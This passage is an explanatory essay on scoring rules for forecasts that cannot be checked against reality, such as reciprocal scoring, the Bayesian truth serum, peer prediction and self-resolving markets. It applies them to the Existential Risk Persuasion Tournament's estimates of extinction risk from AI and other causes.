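Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021 they asked 1,284 people (after exclusions for inattention and other reasons) to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the price of oil, the temperature in New York and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. One group competed for $100 prizes by trying to predict the outcomes accurately, and a second by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. A third group could win the prizes only by lottery.

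The median error was almost the same in the group scored against the panel as in the group scored against reality. In standard deviations from the lottery group's average, where lower is better, the median was −0.52 for the panel group, −0.53 for the reality group and −0.34 for the lottery group. When the researchers also scored the ranges people gave around their central forecasts, the reality group did slightly better than the panel group, with −0.61 compared with −0.51.

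People evidently worked about as hard to match a good panel's forecasts as to match the facts. But the panel was much more accurate than they were, and every question came with a link to past data. A panel that forecasts oil prices well over four weeks is a reasonable substitute for the actual price. We have no such evidence for any panel that forecasts whether humanity will die out.

The second experiment used questions whose answers nobody could check. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American lives would be saved by each of 13 policies against COVID-19, such as a mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order. The teams had no contact, but they ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven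 said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

The teams also forecast total deaths, and this time the true figures became known. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Other projections for 2020 were similar, so there is no reason to blame the scoring method for that year's error. But if the other team's median was 280,000, a forecaster who correctly said 379,000 would have lost money for being 99,000 away from it.

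### Answers more common than people expected

The behavioral economist Drazen Prelec proposed a different method in 2004, called the Bayesian truth serum. It asks each person for her own answer and for the share of people she thinks will give each answer. Let *x* be the share who actually give her answer, and *y* the average share that people predicted for it. (This is a geometric average, which means averaging the logarithms.) Her answer earns

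ln(*x* / *y*).

A respondent's score is positive when her answer is more common than people predicted and negative when it is less common. She also gets a score for predicting how others will answer, which is zero if her predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise.

For example, suppose an organizer asks many engineers whether they think their industry is heading for a disaster. They all start out thinking it equally likely that 60% or 20% of engineers privately believe this. A worried engineer treats her own worry as evidence for the higher figure, gives it a 75% chance, and so predicts that 50% will say yes. An unworried one gives the higher figure a 33% chance and predicts that 33% will say yes. If everyone else is honest, the two answers earn the following scores.

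| Answer | Score if 60% are worried | Score if 20% are worried | Average a worried engineer expects | Average an unworried engineer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| No | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.19 | 0.05 |

Worried and unworried engineers both do best by telling the truth. A worried engineer expects people to underestimate how common her worry is, because those who aren't worried haven't had the experience that led her to raise her own estimate.

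This method gives people with minority views a better chance of scoring well than reciprocal scoring does. If only 5% of engineers say yes but people had predicted 2%, each of the 5% scores 0.92. The method seems to have some effect in practice, since Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which it made answers to online surveys more honest. But the "truth" in its name means sincerity, rather than accuracy. If all of Camping's followers had said that the Rapture was coming in May and predicted that all the others would say so too, each would have scored zero, the same as if they had all denied it and predicted unanimous denial. The proof also requires a large group whose members start from the same assumptions, which people who disagree about extinction often don't.

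### Predicting one other person's report

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser, introduced peer prediction. The organizer turns one person's report into a forecast of what another person will report, then scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. The method works with as few as two people.

Suppose Yara and Zack separately inspect a dam. Half of all dams are faulty, and an inspector finds cracks in 80% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones. If Yara finds cracks, the chance that Zack also finds them is 68%, and if she doesn't, it is 32%. The organizer uses these figures to turn Yara's report into a forecast that Zack will report cracks, entering 68% if she reports them and 32% if she doesn't. Yara's forecast gets a Brier score, where lower is better. If she has seen cracks and Zack is honest, her expected score is 0.22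 if she reports them and 0.35 if she hides them, so she does better by telling the truth.

They can score better still by always reporting cracks without visiting the dam. The outcome the organizer forecast at 68% then always happens, and each gets a Brier score of 0.10. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing strategy alone and their reports reveal nothing about the dam. In 2014 Alice Gao and colleagues tested a form of peer prediction in an online game. They found that players learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, but that most were honest when the payment didn't depend on anyone else's report.

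The organizer also has to know how often inspectors find cracks in good and bad dams. Engineers could measure this, but for extinction he would need to know how often experts are alarmed in worlds that are about to end.

### Letting the last trader decide

The most ambitious proposal comes from Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with some small fixed probability, and the last person's forecast then serves as the outcome. The organizer pays the others according to how far they moved the market toward it. A forecaster who moves the probability from *u* to *v* when the final forecast is *r* earns

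*r* ln(*v* / *u*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *v*) / (1 − *u*)).

If Yara moves the market from 50% to 60% and the final forecast is 70%, she earns 0.06. She would have earned 0.08 for moving it to 70% and lost 0.07 for moving it to 90%.

The last forecaster will have seen Yara's forecast and all the others. If Yara is honest, she expects later information to leave the forecast unchanged on average, so her best guess of the final forecast is her own belief. She may still be tempted to exaggerate, because the last forecaster will partly believe her and she can earn more when they agree on a confident forecast than on an uncertain one. Srinivasan and colleagues deal with this by paying the last *k* forecasters a flat fee and scoring everyone before them against the final forecast. This ensures that plenty of other information arrives after each scored forecast, so exaggerating it hardly affects the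 final one.

Suppose each later forecaster privately learns something that points the right way 70% of the time. The formula guarantees that 45 of them are enough to keep the final forecast Yara expects within one percentage point of her true belief, whatever she reports. If their information is right 90% of the time, 11 are enough. With *k* at 45 and an average of 95 participants, a forecaster has about a 38% chance of getting only the flat fee.

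The proof that honesty is an equilibrium needs five assumptions:

- Everyone is rational and indifferent to risk, and everyone knows this.
- They all start from the same probabilities, and know that too.
- Different private information always leads to different forecasts, so later forecasters can work out what earlier ones knew.
- Given the truth, each person's information is independent of everyone else's.
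- Nobody's information is almost worthless or almost conclusive.

The second and fourth are especially doubtful for extinction. Hanson and Yudkowsky can each read everything the other has written and still disagree, which suggests they started from different assumptions. If 45 forecasters have all read the same three essays about AI, the organizer has far fewer than 45 independent pieces of information to offset an exaggeration.

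The market handles uninformative answers better than the simple inspection scheme does. If every forecaster repeats the previous number, nobody improves on it, so they earn nothing beyond any flat fees. Honest forecasters earn more on average. But a forecaster who has to spend a week on research to earn a few cents may prefer to repeat the last number. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the question of effort for future work. They also describe the few tests of related methods as mixed, and say their design most needs a practical test.

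*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, is skeptical of the simpler idea of an ordinary market that settles at its own final price. Such a market is a bubble, since a ticket is worth only what the last traders think it is worth. In research published in 2019, traders correctly predicted 75% of the results when scientists repeated earlier experiments. The repetitions took so long that the researchers settled the market at its final prices. But the traders had expected real results to settle it, which gave them the usual reasons to be accurate, so their success isn't evidence for or against markets that traders know will settle at the final price.

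### The tournament on human extinction

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (March 2022), Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. They recommended also scoring people on how well they predict one another's judgments, including which questions others find revealing and which explanations they find insightful.

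The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring for questions about the distant future in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Participants gave their own probabilities and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. The organizers could score those predictions as soon as everyone had answered.

The headline figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cover all causes together. The table also gives the figures for AI, for which the experts are AI specialists. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

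| By 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts and superforecasters were expected to reach a consensus by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill. Alexander recounts in *The Extinction Tournament* that they didn't in most categories of risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side's forecasts changed much over four months of discussion, even with rewards for good arguments.

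These numbers come from a tournament that ended in 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. We can't infer what the 169 participants would say now from the institute's newer figures, such as the 20% and 0.12% at the end of its 2023 debate, because the institute chose the debaters for their opinions and consulted only a handful of superforecasters for its conditional trees.

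The failure to agree is a problem for reciprocal scoring. Anna, Bob and Charlie had a reason to be honest because they believed that hard work would lead everyone to the same number. The participants in the tournament worked hard for months, and the AI experts still put the probability of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. An expert who understood this, and whose prize depended on matching the superforecasters, would have had an incentive to write 0.38% while believing 3%.

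Asking for the two numbers separately avoids this, because she can report both. But then the prize rewards her for understanding the superforecasters and gives her no particular reason to think hard about her own 3%. The estimates in the table may well be honest in the way that answers to a careful opinion poll are, since nobody gained by lying.

### When the best guessers hold the usual view

The participants who best predicted the others' answers also tended to give the lowest probabilities of disaster from AI, while those most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. These scores measure how well participants predicted one another's answers, so they don't show that the worried participants were worse at forecasting AI disaster itself.

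A simpler explanation is that most people assume others think more or less as they do. Suppose Xavier and Zoe both predict the superforecasters' median by writing down their own probability. Xavier says 0.5% and Zoe says 10%, so he comes very close and she is off by a factor of about 26, though he has shown no more insight into AI or superforecasters than she has. On AI, the superforecasters outnumbered the experts by about three to one, so a participant who assumed others agreed with him was likely to do well if he thought like a superforecaster.

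The designers mainly guard against shared mistakes by choosing people who have been right before. This works if people who are accurate on questions with known answers are also accurate on questions without them, and the tournament gives little support for that so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall on questions settled by mid-2025, so an organizer can't use past accuracy to decide which group should be the standard for the other.

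Karger and colleagues describe a variant that better represents minority views. J. Peter Scoblic and colleagues identified four schools of thought about China and proposed scoring forecasters on how well they predict what each school would say. Under this rule, a skeptic about AI could win only by also learning how people who worry about AI reason, and a small school's views would not be lost in a single median. Someone still has to decide which schools to include, and a person could predict all four perfectly without knowing which one is right.

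Once the 2030 questions have answers, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to ask whether people who were accurate over five to eight years hold different views about extinction. It could also check whether the people who best guessed other participants' answers in 2022 were better at forecasting events. If they were no better than average, their low estimates of extinction risk will deserve no extra weight.
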